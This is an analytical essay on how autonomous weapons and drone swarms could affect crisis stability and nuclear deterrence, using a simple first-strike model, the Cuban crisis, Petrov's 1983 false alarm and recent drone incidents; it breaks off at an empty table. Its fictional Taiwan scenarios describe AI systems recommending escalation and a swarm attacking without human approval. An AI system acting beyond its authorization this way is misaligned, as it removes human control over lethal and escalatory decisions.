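A threat is more credible if the person making it cannot back down. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

In the 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz applied this idea to autonomous weapons by imagining the 1962 blockade of Cuba enforced by machines that fire without orders. President Kennedy announced the real blockade, which he called a naval quarantine, on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles from the island, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. Moscow might have hoped that Kennedy would lose his nerve when a Soviet ship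 reached the line, but it could have had no such hope if machines had enforced the blockade. Kennedy would also have been unable to spare a freighter whose captain had not yet received Moscow's order to turn round, or one that had drifted across the line at night.

According to the historian Dobbs, flexibility mattered in 1962 because much of the danger came from events that neither leader could fully control. American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its officers had heard nothing from Moscow for two days and thought the Americans were trying to sink them, while the Americans did not know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. As Leys recounts, the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to the torpedo's use because he did not believe the submarine was under attack. A program authorised to fire in self-defence might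 have classified the explosions as an attack, and no officer would have been there to object.

The idea that automation makes threats more credible has some support. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a mathematical study, finds value in committing in advance to costly actions that reflect how much a state cares about a dispute. It names laws and automated algorithms as two ways to do so, and cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz that found people perceive automated systems as a commitment. An article in War on the Rocks applies the idea to nuclear weapons, arguing that handing the launch decision to a computer lets leaders "more literally tie their hands", but it also warns that computers can malfunction.

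An important objection from Horowitz is that leaders rarely want to give up control over escalation, and that armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control. A government might still give up some control if it doubted that anyone would believe an ordinary threat.

Another problem with commitment by software is that a rival cannot see it. The driver in Chicken throws away the steering wheel in full view, but an autonomous weapon may look identical to a remotely controlled one, as Altmann and Sauer point out in discussing how inspectors could enforce a ban. Engineers can also change the software within minutes. Moscow would have had to take Kennedy's word that the machines would fire without an order. If it did not believe him, Kennedy would have given up his flexibility and gained nothing.

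To make the commitment convincing, a government might have to give up the ability to recall its weapons. Leys gives an example in which the United States places autonomous weapons near North Korea's border with the South and programs them to strike if a large number of North Korean troops cross it. South Korea might suspect that the United States would call the weapons off at the last moment, so the weapons would have to cut their link to American commanders as soon as their software triggered a strike. A software error or a large military exercise could then start a war that both sides would otherwise have avoided.

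Replacing soldiers with machines can also weaken a commitment. The strategist Thomas Schelling observed that a small American force abroad cannot stop an invasion, but the deaths of its soldiers would make it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. Losing robots would not create that pressure. If robots replaced the American troops in South Korea, the country might be less confident that the United States would defend it, and might build up its own forces in response. So although automation may make a threat more credible by removing a leader's choice, it may also make one less credible by removing the soldiers whose deaths would push the leader to act.

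Schelling also argued that coercion requires a credible assurance as well as a credible threat, because an opponent who expects an attack either way has no reason to give in. Leys imagines the United States ordering autonomous submarines to sink any Chinese warship they meet, shortly before both sides destroy each other's communications. Two weeks later the governments agree to a ceasefire, but news of it does not reach the submarines, and one sinks a cruiser. The United States has to admit that it cannot call the others off, and China leaves the negotiations.

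In the 2020 article, Leys proposes two partial solutions. Very low frequency radio, which carries little data but is useful as a backup, could signal to a submarine whether the war was still on. If that failed too, the submarine could stop hunting after a set time without confirmation, such as 72 hours. Both measures make accidents after a ceasefire less likely, but they make the original threat less absolute, because a rival could jam the radio and wait three days.

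### A model of the fear of surprise attack

Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side may strike first only because it expects the other to, and each knows the other is reasoning the same way. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how autonomous weapons could affect this fear.

Northland has to decide whether to attack Southland's forces or wait. It loses *a* if it strikes first, whatever Southland was planning, and a larger amount, *b*, if Southland strikes first. If both sides wait, neither loses anything.

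| Cost to Northland | Southland would not have attacked | Southland would have attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Northland strikes first | a | a |
| Northland waits | 0 | b |

If Northland believes that the chance of being attacked is *q*, the expected cost of waiting is *q* × *b*. Northland does better by striking first when that is greater than *a*, or when

q > a/b

Let *b* be 100. If Northland loses 40 by striking first, it should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. Suppose swarms reduce this loss to 10, because no crews are at risk and the attack overwhelms Southland's defences. The threshold falls to 10%, so a much weaker suspicion would justify a strike. Speed can also make it worse to be struck first. In a talk reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz observed that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner, as well as victory.

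Now suppose that Northland puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 9%. This is below the new threshold, so it waits. But it also believes that if Southland does not attack on purpose, there is a 2% chance that Southland's swarms will attack without orders. The total chance of being attacked is

q = 0.09 + (0.91 × 0.02) = 0.1082

or about 10.8%. Northland now has a reason to strike first, even though no accident has happened and it still thinks a deliberate attack is unlikely. Southland can do the same calculation. Once it realises that Northland may strike, its own estimate of the danger rises, perhaps far above 10%, and it has a reason to attack before Northland does.

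The accident risk changes Northland's decision only because its 9% estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack is so close to the 10% threshold. A 2% accident risk makes a difference only for estimates between about 8.2% and 10%, whereas the lower losses from striking first change the decision for any estimate between 10% and 40%. In this model, a weapon that gives the first attacker an advantage is therefore more dangerous than one that sometimes malfunctions.

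The calculation also uses the same loss for an accidental attack as for a deliberate one. If a single stray boat causes a loss of 5 instead of 100, the expected loss from waiting is only about 9.1, and Northland should wait. For a 2% risk of an accident to change the decision, the accident would have to cause a loss of about 55, more than half that of a full surprise attack. A random fault in one boat would rarely cause that much damage, but a shared software fault that made the whole swarm attack might.

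The assumption that Northland can strike first for a cost of 10 is a more basic weakness. If Southland would have waited, Northland's strike starts a war that would not otherwise have happened, and *a* has to include the whole cost of that war. Horowitz and colleagues quote Schelling's condition for a stable balance, that "neither, in striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back". If Southland can hit back hard, with conventional forces, allies or nuclear weapons, *a* comes close to *b* and the threshold approaches 100%. A swarm that sinks twelve patrol boats but leaves the rest of Southland's armed forces intact gives Northland little reason to strike.

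Northland also has more than two options. It can scatter its ships, put its forces on alert, pull back or telephone Southland. But waiting can put it at a disadvantage if Southland is using the time to bring in reinforcements. Real leaders do not know these probabilities to the nearest percentage point, and they may care more about their allies, their voters or the legality of an attack. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whose work Horowitz and colleagues cite, concluded in 1995 that countries almost never start wars to pre-empt an expected attack. That record suggests that the actual disadvantages of striking first have usually been large. It includes no crises between two countries with large autonomous swarms, so such weapons might still reduce those disadvantages.

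### How swarms could make a crisis more stable

The same model shows how swarms could make a crisis safer. If cheap drones are better at stopping an attack than at carrying one out, a first strike achieves less and the attacker loses more. Northland then has little hope of a quick victory and little reason to fear a quick defeat. For example, if strong defences raise its loss from striking first from 10 to 30 and cut its loss from being struck from 100 to 50, it should attack only if it thinks an attack on itself is more than 60% likely.

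Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, summarises work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that makes this outcome plausible. In their mathematical analysis, a build-up of some weapons first helps attackers and later helps defenders, and they suggest that drone swarms may follow this pattern. One possible reason is that a small force of defensive drones leaves gaps that attackers can get through, while a large enough force covers every approach. A crisis early in a build-up could still be dangerous, because attackers would have the advantage. Precision-guided missiles seem to keep favouring attackers as their numbers grow, and real armed forces would have both missiles and drones.

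How a swarm is organised also affects crisis stability. Jacquelyn Schneider, whose work Grauer reviews in the same article, argues that crises are less stable when armed forces depend on centralised information systems that an enemy could knock out, and more stable when they use dispersed networks. Decentralised swarms therefore have an advantage to weigh against their unpredictability. A swarm controlled entirely by one mother ship gives the enemy a single target worth destroying at the outset, so its owner has more reason to use the swarm before losing it.

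Leaders may hold back because they do not trust their own weapons. Horowitz's 2019 article, as Grauer summarises it, accepts that speed could encourage first strikes but argues that doubts about the reliability of one's own machines, and about how the enemy's are programmed to respond, could discourage them. The model can include the first of these doubts. Suppose that Northland's surprise attack has a 2% chance of failing so badly that it suffers the full cost of 100. The expected cost of striking first becomes

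(0.98 × 10) + (0.02 × 100) = 11.8

and the threshold rises to 11.8%. Northland's estimate of the danger, including Southland's possible accidents, was 10.8%, so it now waits. Unreliable machines make the other side more frightening, but they also make a first strike less attractive, and in this example the second effect is just large enough to cancel the first.

Political choices may matter more than any of this. Caitlin Talmadge, also in Grauer's review, studied new weapons and command technologies during the Cold War and found that they rarely created pressure to escalate by themselves, and more often accelerated pressure that came from leaders' political aims and military plans. If that holds for swarms, two governments determined to avoid a war should be able to get through a malfunction without fighting, but if they are already preparing to fight, they may treat it as confirmation that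 the war has begun.

Fear of accidents restrains leaders only if they know how unreliable their weapons are. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people expect too much of a new technology at first and later trust it too little. In the early period, they are also less likely to look for errors. In the model, a government that wrongly believed its surprise attack could not fail would use a threshold of 10% instead of 11.8%, and it would strike. Leaders may therefore be least cautious when swarms are new, which is also when the weapons are most likely to fail.

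## How swarms could affect nuclear deterrence

The first-strike model implies that a surprise attack has little appeal against a country that would have enough surviving nuclear weapons to retaliate. Nuclear powers therefore put missiles on trucks that keep moving and in submarines that hide at sea. They also need radars to detect an attack and radio links to carry the order to retaliate. A swarm carrying no nuclear warheads could still affect deterrence if it could find or damage any of these systems, or if it merely seemed able to.

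A government that doubts its second-strike capability can protect it in ways that make an accident more likely. It can disperse its missiles from their bases, which a rival may mistake for preparations to launch. It can delegate launch authority to local commanders, which means more people could make a fatal mistake. Or it can plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, in which case a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system combined automation with delegation. Accounts differ, but in most of those Horowitz reviews, a computer that detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff would have passed launch authority to local commanders.

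### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

The closest real case is Ukraine's Operation Spider Web, in June 2025, in which cheap conventional drones destroyed Russian aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, the operation used 117 drones, and Ukrainian officials said it hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. CSIS reports that the drones located and struck their targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft, but Just Security reports that operators made the final choice of targets. CSIS does not describe the drones communicating with each other, so this was probably a mass attack without coordination between the drones. Russia's doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to retaliate. CSIS judged that the operation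 met this condition, but Moscow's public reaction was muted and it showed no public sign of changing its nuclear posture.

Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council concluded that analysts exaggerate the danger of nuclear escalation after conventional attacks on nuclear forces. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, noted that Moscow's years of warnings about a nuclear response did not deter Kyiv from attacking.

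However, the attack did not come close to disarming Russia, because bombers carry only 586 of its estimated 2,832 strategic warheads. Most of the rest are on land-based missiles and submarines. Starchak (2025) adds in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that Russia now uses its bombers mainly for conventional war, so an attack on them no longer carries the risk of nuclear retaliation that it once did. Ukraine also seems to have been selective. The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, cited in Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025), noted that Ukraine apparently spared the Tu-160 bombers, which Moscow had reportedly not used against it.

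Massa accepts that a state might use nuclear weapons to stop an attack that threatened a large part of its arsenal. The attacker's identity probably matters too. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow the drone attack. It might have interpreted the same losses very differently if the drones had been American. Russia reacted more sharply when it perceived Western involvement in an attack. After Ukraine struck Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, a Russian deputy foreign minister warned that the United States was underestimating the response it might face.

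### Four ways a swarm might threaten nuclear forces

Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes four missions that swarms might carry out against a nuclear power. Drones have already partly carried out some of these missions, but others may never be practical.

Drone swarms could help an attacker find mobile nuclear missiles. The drones would search for missile trucks and their communications, and AI would combine their data with other intelligence quickly enough to direct an attack. The drones would also have to survive in defended airspace, tell a truck from a decoy and track it until a weapon arrives. Horowitz and colleagues note that one optimistic analysis relies on satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft helping to fill the gaps. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 16 kilometres between passes.

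The attacker also has to destroy nearly every truck at once, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

or about 8%, and on average two or three launchers survive. For a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker would need to destroy each launcher with a probability of about 99.8%. The outcomes might not be independent, though. If every truck relied on the same type of camouflage and the swarm's software learned to see through it, the chance of losing them all would be much higher.

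**Helping missiles reach their targets.** Johnson suggests that swarming could enhance existing conventional and nuclear missiles. He expects AI to improve the missiles' targeting and to help drone swarms survive missile defences. This is a forecast about future software, and better targeting would not let a missile hit a launcher whose location is unknown. If swarms also helped missiles get past defences, they could make a crisis safer, because a government that is confident its missiles will get through has less reason to launch them early.

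**Suppressing defences.** A swarm carrying jammers, cyberweapons or missiles could blind radars and overwhelm air defences to clear the way for a larger attack. This is the most plausible of the four, because Ukrainian drones have already struck both early-warning radars and air bases. The larger attack would still have to find the hidden weapons, but a government that has just lost several radars may act before it knows whether the attack can do so. Johnson adds that swarms could instead protect nuclear forces by forming a wall that absorbs or distracts incoming missiles, though this concept is also unproven.

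Swarms of underwater, surface and flying drones could search together for submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Some observers thought that vessels such as Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship designed to look for submarines, might make submarines detectable throughout the oceans. Johnson reports strong objections: a drone's sensors probably cannot detect a deeply submerged submarine, its batteries limit its range, and submarines patrol vast areas.

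According to Horowitz and colleagues, the drones must detect an object, establish that it is a missile submarine, and track it for hours or days while a weapon comes within range. Underwater messages travel short distances and carry little data, so the drones may need surface relays, which an enemy can jam. To disarm a country, the drones would have to complete all these steps against every submarine at almost the same time.

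Narrow passages are easier to search than the open ocean, but only British and Chinese missile submarines have to use them to reach their main targets, and China also has mobile land-based missiles that can reach the United States. Both sides of this debate cite the British rear admiral John Gower. Johnson uses Gower's work to suggest that an even spread of sensors might make an open-ocean search viable, while Horowitz and colleagues cite his view that searching even a narrow passage would probably take many sensors.

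In 2020, some experts thought a reliable swarm for hunting submarines was at least a decade away. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes swarming technology in general as not yet fully mature.

### When fear is enough

Johnson argues that swarms could be dangerous even if they do not work, because governments act on what they believe. In one of his examples, the United States programs underwater drones to threaten only China's attack submarines, which carry no nuclear weapons. Chinese commanders cannot see how the drones are programmed, and because their fleet of missile submarines is small, they may fear that the drones are there to neutralise it. Horowitz and colleagues doubt the technology but share the concern that a government that wrongly believes its arsenal is vulnerable may raise its alert level or delegate launch authority.

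Swarms of underwater drones could affect nuclear deterrence even if they could not find a country's missile submarines, because its leaders might fear that they could. This is plausible but hard to test, since almost any new weapon could frighten someone. The fear would also have to persist despite advice from the country's own submariners, who know the limits of sonar and batteries. Russia's response to American missile defences suggests that such fears can persist despite expert advice. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate. Yet in 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a huge nuclear warhead and presented it as a response to those defences. This is not clear evidence of fear, because prestige and bargaining may also have played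 a part.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Johnson has since described the discussion of AI and deterrence as "largely a theoretical and speculative endeavor". That description applies to fears about swarms as well as to the technology, and no government is known to have changed its nuclear posture because of a swarm.

### The stability-instability paradox

Two nuclear-armed states may still fight even if swarms never threaten their missiles or submarines and each remains certain that the other can retaliate. In the 1960s the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a more stable nuclear balance makes smaller conflicts more likely. If neither government would ever choose nuclear war, each can risk a border clash and trust the other to keep it limited. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox.

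Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, contrasts two versions of the paradox. In the "red-line" version, fear of nuclear war limits the fighting, so a small clash has a negligible chance of becoming nuclear. In the "brinkmanship" version, governments deliberately create a risk of uncontrolled escalation to pressure the other side into making concessions, so every clash carries some chance of nuclear war. A swarm that its operator cannot fully control is a limited problem in the first version but a serious one in the second, because it adds to a danger that leaders are already exploiting.

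Safer technology might not help much in the brinkmanship version. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, compared it to fitting better brakes to the cars in a game of Chicken, which would lead the drivers to go faster to be equally frightening. Similarly, leaders who trusted their swarms to stop on command might send them closer to a rival's ships.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) calls this a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers. The conflict does not settle which version of the stability-instability paradox is right. Nuclear deterrence may have kept the fighting limited, or both governments may have taken a gamble that happened to end well. Research on the paradox also relies heavily on this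 rivalry and the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. The expectation of conflict could even be what leads countries to acquire nuclear weapons, rather than the weapons making conflict more likely.

The paradox is also hard to reconcile with the fear that swarms will undermine retaliation. If swarms made the nuclear stalemate less secure, then by Snyder's reasoning states would be more cautious about small wars. Both dangers could still occur together when one arsenal is much larger than the other, because the stronger side might feel safe enough to take risks with its swarms while the weaker side feared losing its missiles.

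### Two fictional wars over Taiwan

Johnson supports the brinkmanship version with two fictional conflicts set in 2030. The first begins at 6.30 a.m., when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. Disinformation and cyberattacks spread. By 7.20 an American AI system has recommended a show of force, and Washington sends an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait. A Chinese AI system warns that the Americans may be about to strike first and recommends attacking Guam and other US assets with conventional weapons. Chinese leaders approve the attack at 7.50. Five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear response, and the exchange that follows kills millions.

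Swarms play almost no part in this story. The Chinese vessel only gets in the way, and people authorise each attack. The danger comes from software that advises leaders who have no time to question it, much as in the earlier story by three US officers about a flash war without fully autonomous weapons.

In the second story, China has invaded Taiwan. A Chinese swarm that is out of contact with its commanders receives a distress signal from underwater drones and attacks an American aircraft carrier without human approval. The United States responds with a conventional strike on the Yulin naval base, where China keeps its nuclear-armed submarines. China interprets the strike as an attempt to destroy its sea-based deterrent. It attacks American bases in Japan and Guam, then detonates a nuclear weapon at high altitude off Hawaii to disable electronics. The swarm's attack is accidental escalation,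 and the strike on Yulin is inadvertent escalation.

Stories like these can show that a nuclear war could start without any government wanting one. They can also show which step matters. The second war might have stayed conventional if the Americans had bombed a base with no missile submarines. Planners could apply that lesson whether or not a swarm started the fighting.

Johnson's scenarios cannot establish how likely the sequence is, because he decides what everybody does. In an equally plausible version of the first story, the Chinese leaders wait 20 minutes and the American bomber returns to base. Johnson says the scenarios are meant to illustrate, not predict, and admits that such fiction is hard to prove wrong. But he also concludes that they support the brinkmanship version over the red-line version. That goes too far, because the two versions differ only on the size of the risk.

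Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has eight steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a less than 6% chance of happening. But nuclear war isn't necessarily unlikely just because one scenario is, since many other sequences could lead to it.

### Why confident governments may automate less

Johnson worries that rivalry will push governments into using unsafe AI too early. Horowitz thinks this depends above all on how secure they feel. A government that is confident of its second-strike capability has little reason to risk more accidents for the sake of a faster system, but one that expects to lose its weapons within minutes may accept that risk. By this reasoning, the United States should be reluctant to automate its nuclear forces, while North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted. US policy has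 been consistent with this so far. In 2022 the Pentagon committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Russia fits this pattern less well, because it has a large arsenal but has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. Horowitz suggests that it relies more on nuclear weapons because it sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's. He also suggests that autocrats might automate because they trust machines more than officers who could disobey them. Both explanations fit Russia and North Korea, so neither case can be used to tell which is right. China may be a better test, because its interest in risky automation should decline as its arsenal grows if the motive is insecurity, but not if it is distrust of its own officers.

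Horowitz considers the early phase of overconfidence in the technology the most dangerous for nuclear stability, but the later phase of excessive distrust also carries risks. In the American Civil War, Union generals kept to familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. A nuclear command that similarly distrusted a good warning system might miss evidence that an alarm was false. With more experience, expectations should come to match what the technology can do, although Horowitz thinks a little remaining distrust could be a useful safeguard in missile warning.

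Nuclear warning systems may never reach that last phase. There have been too few real nuclear attacks to train the software on, so developers have to use simulations. Horowitz and colleagues warn that years of accurate performance in peacetime could make leaders trust a system that has never been used in a crisis.

Horowitz also gives several reasons why AI may not make nuclear war more likely. Armed forces test their systems strictly, and have particular reason to do so when a failure could launch a nuclear weapon. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Nuclear powers already plan for defeat in a conventional war, so losing quickly to swarms would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This last argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command links, because a swarm that attacks conventional command also damages nuclear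 command.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely indicated, with its highest confidence rating, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was responsible for alerting the Soviet leadership to an attack, but he correctly reported a malfunction instead.

Petrov did not know that the alarm was false. He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 but acted on his doubt, later describing "a funny feeling in my gut". A program instructed to pass on every alarm of the highest confidence would have reported an attack. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, although his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

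A different officer might have believed the screen. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed their screen, and the crew of the Vincennes ignored accurate data from their computers. A person is a useful check on a machine only if the person does not repeat the machine's errors, which depends on training, time and other sources of information.

A swarm could take away some of that information. If drones had destroyed two radars an hour before the alarm, Petrov would have had less evidence to check the satellite warning against, and much more reason to think a war had begun.

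### What the United States and China have agreed

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

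The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not require a person to check the warnings that inform that decision. In both of Johnson's stories, leaders could keep the commitment and still use nuclear weapons. The commitment also places no limits on conventional swarms, even those that search for missile trucks, blind early-warning radars or attack a base that houses nuclear-armed submarines.

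A newer understanding could in principle go further and cover conventional swarms. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). However, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agreement as covering major military strikes, and neither government has explained how it will work. Following a submarine is not a strike, so a swarm that only trailed Chinese missile submarines out of port could probably operate without breaking either agreement. The fear of losing those submarines might still push Beijing towards launching early.

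## Real crises in which uncrewed craft were shot down, seized or strayed

Several governments have had to decide how to respond after a rival captured or shot down an uncrewed craft, or let one cross a border. None of these craft is known to have belonged to a swarm or to have chosen a target its operator would have rejected, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often control fails. They are more useful for studying how the other state interprets the act and responds.

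### China's seizure of an underwater drone, 2016

On 15 December 2016 the American survey ship USNS Bowditch was trying to recover two underwater drones in the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese submarine rescue vessel launched a small boat and took one of the drones, according to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The drone had just completed a pre-programmed survey route, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016).

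China said the drone was a hazard to navigation. The United States called it a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning no other state may seize it, and demanded it back. The Washington Times (2016) reported on 17 December that the two governments had agreed on its return, and a Chinese ship handed it to an American destroyer within five days of the seizure. China's defence ministry credited "friendly consultations", as quoted in The Maritime Executive's *China Returns Drone*. The Pentagon still called the seizure unlawful, so neither side had to change its legal position.

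The United States had lost very little. The drone used unclassified, commercially available technology (Blanchard, 2016, *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*), and China held no prisoners.

CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, uses the seizure in *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* to show that the thresholds for uncrewed craft are unsettled. Sailors who meet a foreign drone may not know how their standing orders apply to it, and without shared rules, inadvertent escalation becomes more likely. CNA also expects uncrewed craft to give states new options for deliberate escalation, and to make them more willing to use those options because no crew is at risk.

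CNA also found effects that make escalation less likely. A lost drone needs no rescue mission and creates less pressure to retaliate, and commanders can wait longer before firing to protect it. The seizure fits both sets of findings. Taking a drone was probably easier for China than boarding the Bowditch, and the matter was probably easier for Washington to settle.

### Iran's shooting down of an American drone, 2019

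The next American loss was more expensive and came at a more dangerous time. In May 2019 the United States had sent an aircraft carrier and bombers towards Iran, and in June it blamed Iran for attacks on two tankers. At about 4 a.m. on 20 June, an Iranian missile destroyed an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large remotely piloted surveillance drone, over or near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) collected both governments' statements.

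Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the US military said it had been in international airspace, about 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast. The two sides also disagreed about whether the shootdown was intentional. The commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards called it a "clear, decisive, firm and accurate message", but President Trump said it was hard to believe it had been intentional and suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had done it. Three days later, the vice president still doubted that Iran's top leaders had authorised it.

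Trump also pointed out that nobody had been aboard, which he said made "a big, big difference". He still prepared a strike on Iranian radars and missile batteries, but said he stopped it ten minutes before it was due to begin, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He said he considered that disproportionate to the loss of a drone. According to Harper's Magazine's *Weekly Review*, which put the drone's price at $130 million, the United States instead imposed more sanctions and launched a cyberoffensive.

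This is the clearest evidence that losing a machine provokes less than losing a crew, because the person who made the decision gave that as a reason. Iran's account also suggests that crews matter. A Revolutionary Guards commander said an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had also entered Iranian airspace and that Iran chose not to shoot it down, though Iran had an interest in appearing restrained.

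The same restraint might not be repeated next time. Trump objected to killing 150 people over a drone, and that objection would not have ruled out a strike on an unoccupied radar site. Two governments reasoning this way could keep destroying each other's machines until somebody died. The decision also depended on Trump asking about casualties shortly before the attack. With a different president or a lower casualty estimate, the incident might have started a war.

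### Russian drones in Poland, 2025

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, drones crossed into Poland, mainly from Belarus. Poland told the United Nations that 19 had entered. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) cites the Polish prime minister's figure of 21, and Polish prosecutors later counted more than 30. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down at least three, the first time NATO aircraft had engaged potential threats in allied airspace, according to *After Unprecedented Night Of Downing Drones Over Poland* (TWZ, 2025). Nobody died, and prosecutors said the recovered drones were decoys without explosives. The damage to one house probably came from a missile that a NATO aircraft had fired.

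Two days later, Poland's representative told the Security Council, "We know that it was not a mistake", according to the United Nations' *Poland Airspace Breach Sparks Security Council Emergency Meeting as Allies Vow Defense*. In reply, Russia denied aiming at Poland, argued that its drones could not fly that far, and offered consultations. Belarus said that jamming had pushed the drones off course and that it had warned Poland as they approached. The Polish military confirmed the warning.

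Slovenia's representative found it hard to imagine that so many drones had flown so deep into Poland unintentionally. That inference is sound only if the drones would have strayed independently of one another. Russia launched 415 drones at Ukraine on 9 and 10 September. If each had an independent 1% chance of straying into Poland, the chance of 19 or more doing so would be less than one in ten million. But if jamming affected a whole group at once, 19 strays would be little more surprising than one. Some of the drones reportedly carried Polish SIM cards, which does point to a plan. But the same reasoning could be a serious mistake with a swarm, because a fault shared by its drones would look like a coordinated attack.

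NATO's response was limited even though many of its members thought the incursion was deliberate. Euromaidan Press' *NATO jets shoot down Russian drones in Poland* reports that a source in the alliance told Reuters that the first signs pointed to an intentional incursion but that NATO was not treating it as an attack. Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which provides for consultations, rather than Article 5, the collective-defence clause. On 12 September NATO announced a new air-defence mission, Eastern Sentry. Poland read the act as deliberate, so the third event in the chain had happened, but the fighters could destroy the drones without killing any Russians, which helped keep the response small. If the drones had killed a Polish family, shooting them down might not have seemed enough.

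### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states, 2026

In March 2026 Ukrainian drones began coming down in Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland during attacks on Russian oil ports. These incidents are probably the clearest recent cases of uncrewed weapons entering countries their operators did not mean to attack. Ukraine apologised to Finland, where one drone had landed with an unexploded warhead, and blamed Russian jamming. On 7 May a drone exploded at an oil storage site in Rēzekne, Latvia, damaging four empty tanks but hurting nobody. Latvia's defence minister said Ukraine had probably launched it at a target in Russia. Latvia gave Russia's representative a protest note, saying Russia's war had created the danger.

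Latvia readily accepted that the drone that exploded at an oil depot was a friendly state's mistake. Poland rejected the same explanation from Russia, a hostile state, even though the drones recovered in Poland had no explosives. Both countries may have been right, and there were more drones in Poland. Still, the comparison suggests that the relationship between two states can matter more than the damage. If a rival's swarm really did malfunction, the rival would meet the same kind of disbelief as Russia.

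The stray drones also caused a dispute with Russia, which suggested that the Baltic governments were letting Ukraine attack through their airspace. The governments denied this, and a Kremlin spokesman said that Russia would respond to any state that allowed such attacks. An accident between friendly states could therefore give a third state a pretext to widen the war. The drones also did immediate political damage in Latvia, where the defence minister resigned after the failure to stop them and the crisis contributed to the prime minister's resignation.

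Incidents have continued in Poland and the Baltic states. NATO (2026) reported that allies met in August to discuss violations of Polish and Romanian airspace. In November, fighters twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). On 20 November, two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland, and the prime minister called this a likely provocation (PBS News, *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace*, 2026). A week later, a drone briefly entered Latvia, and the military could not identify its origin (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026).

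As these governments deal with more stray craft, they may be learning to respond calmly, but they may also be losing patience. Each new patrol adds another crew that might have to decide within minutes whether to fire.

### Drones between India and Pakistan, 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there on 7 May, and Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft. Drones did not start this fighting, but the next two days are the best evidence so far of how two nuclear powers behave when they attack each other with drones. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs the sequence and warns that much of it remains in dispute.

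| | Pakistan | India |
|---|---|---|
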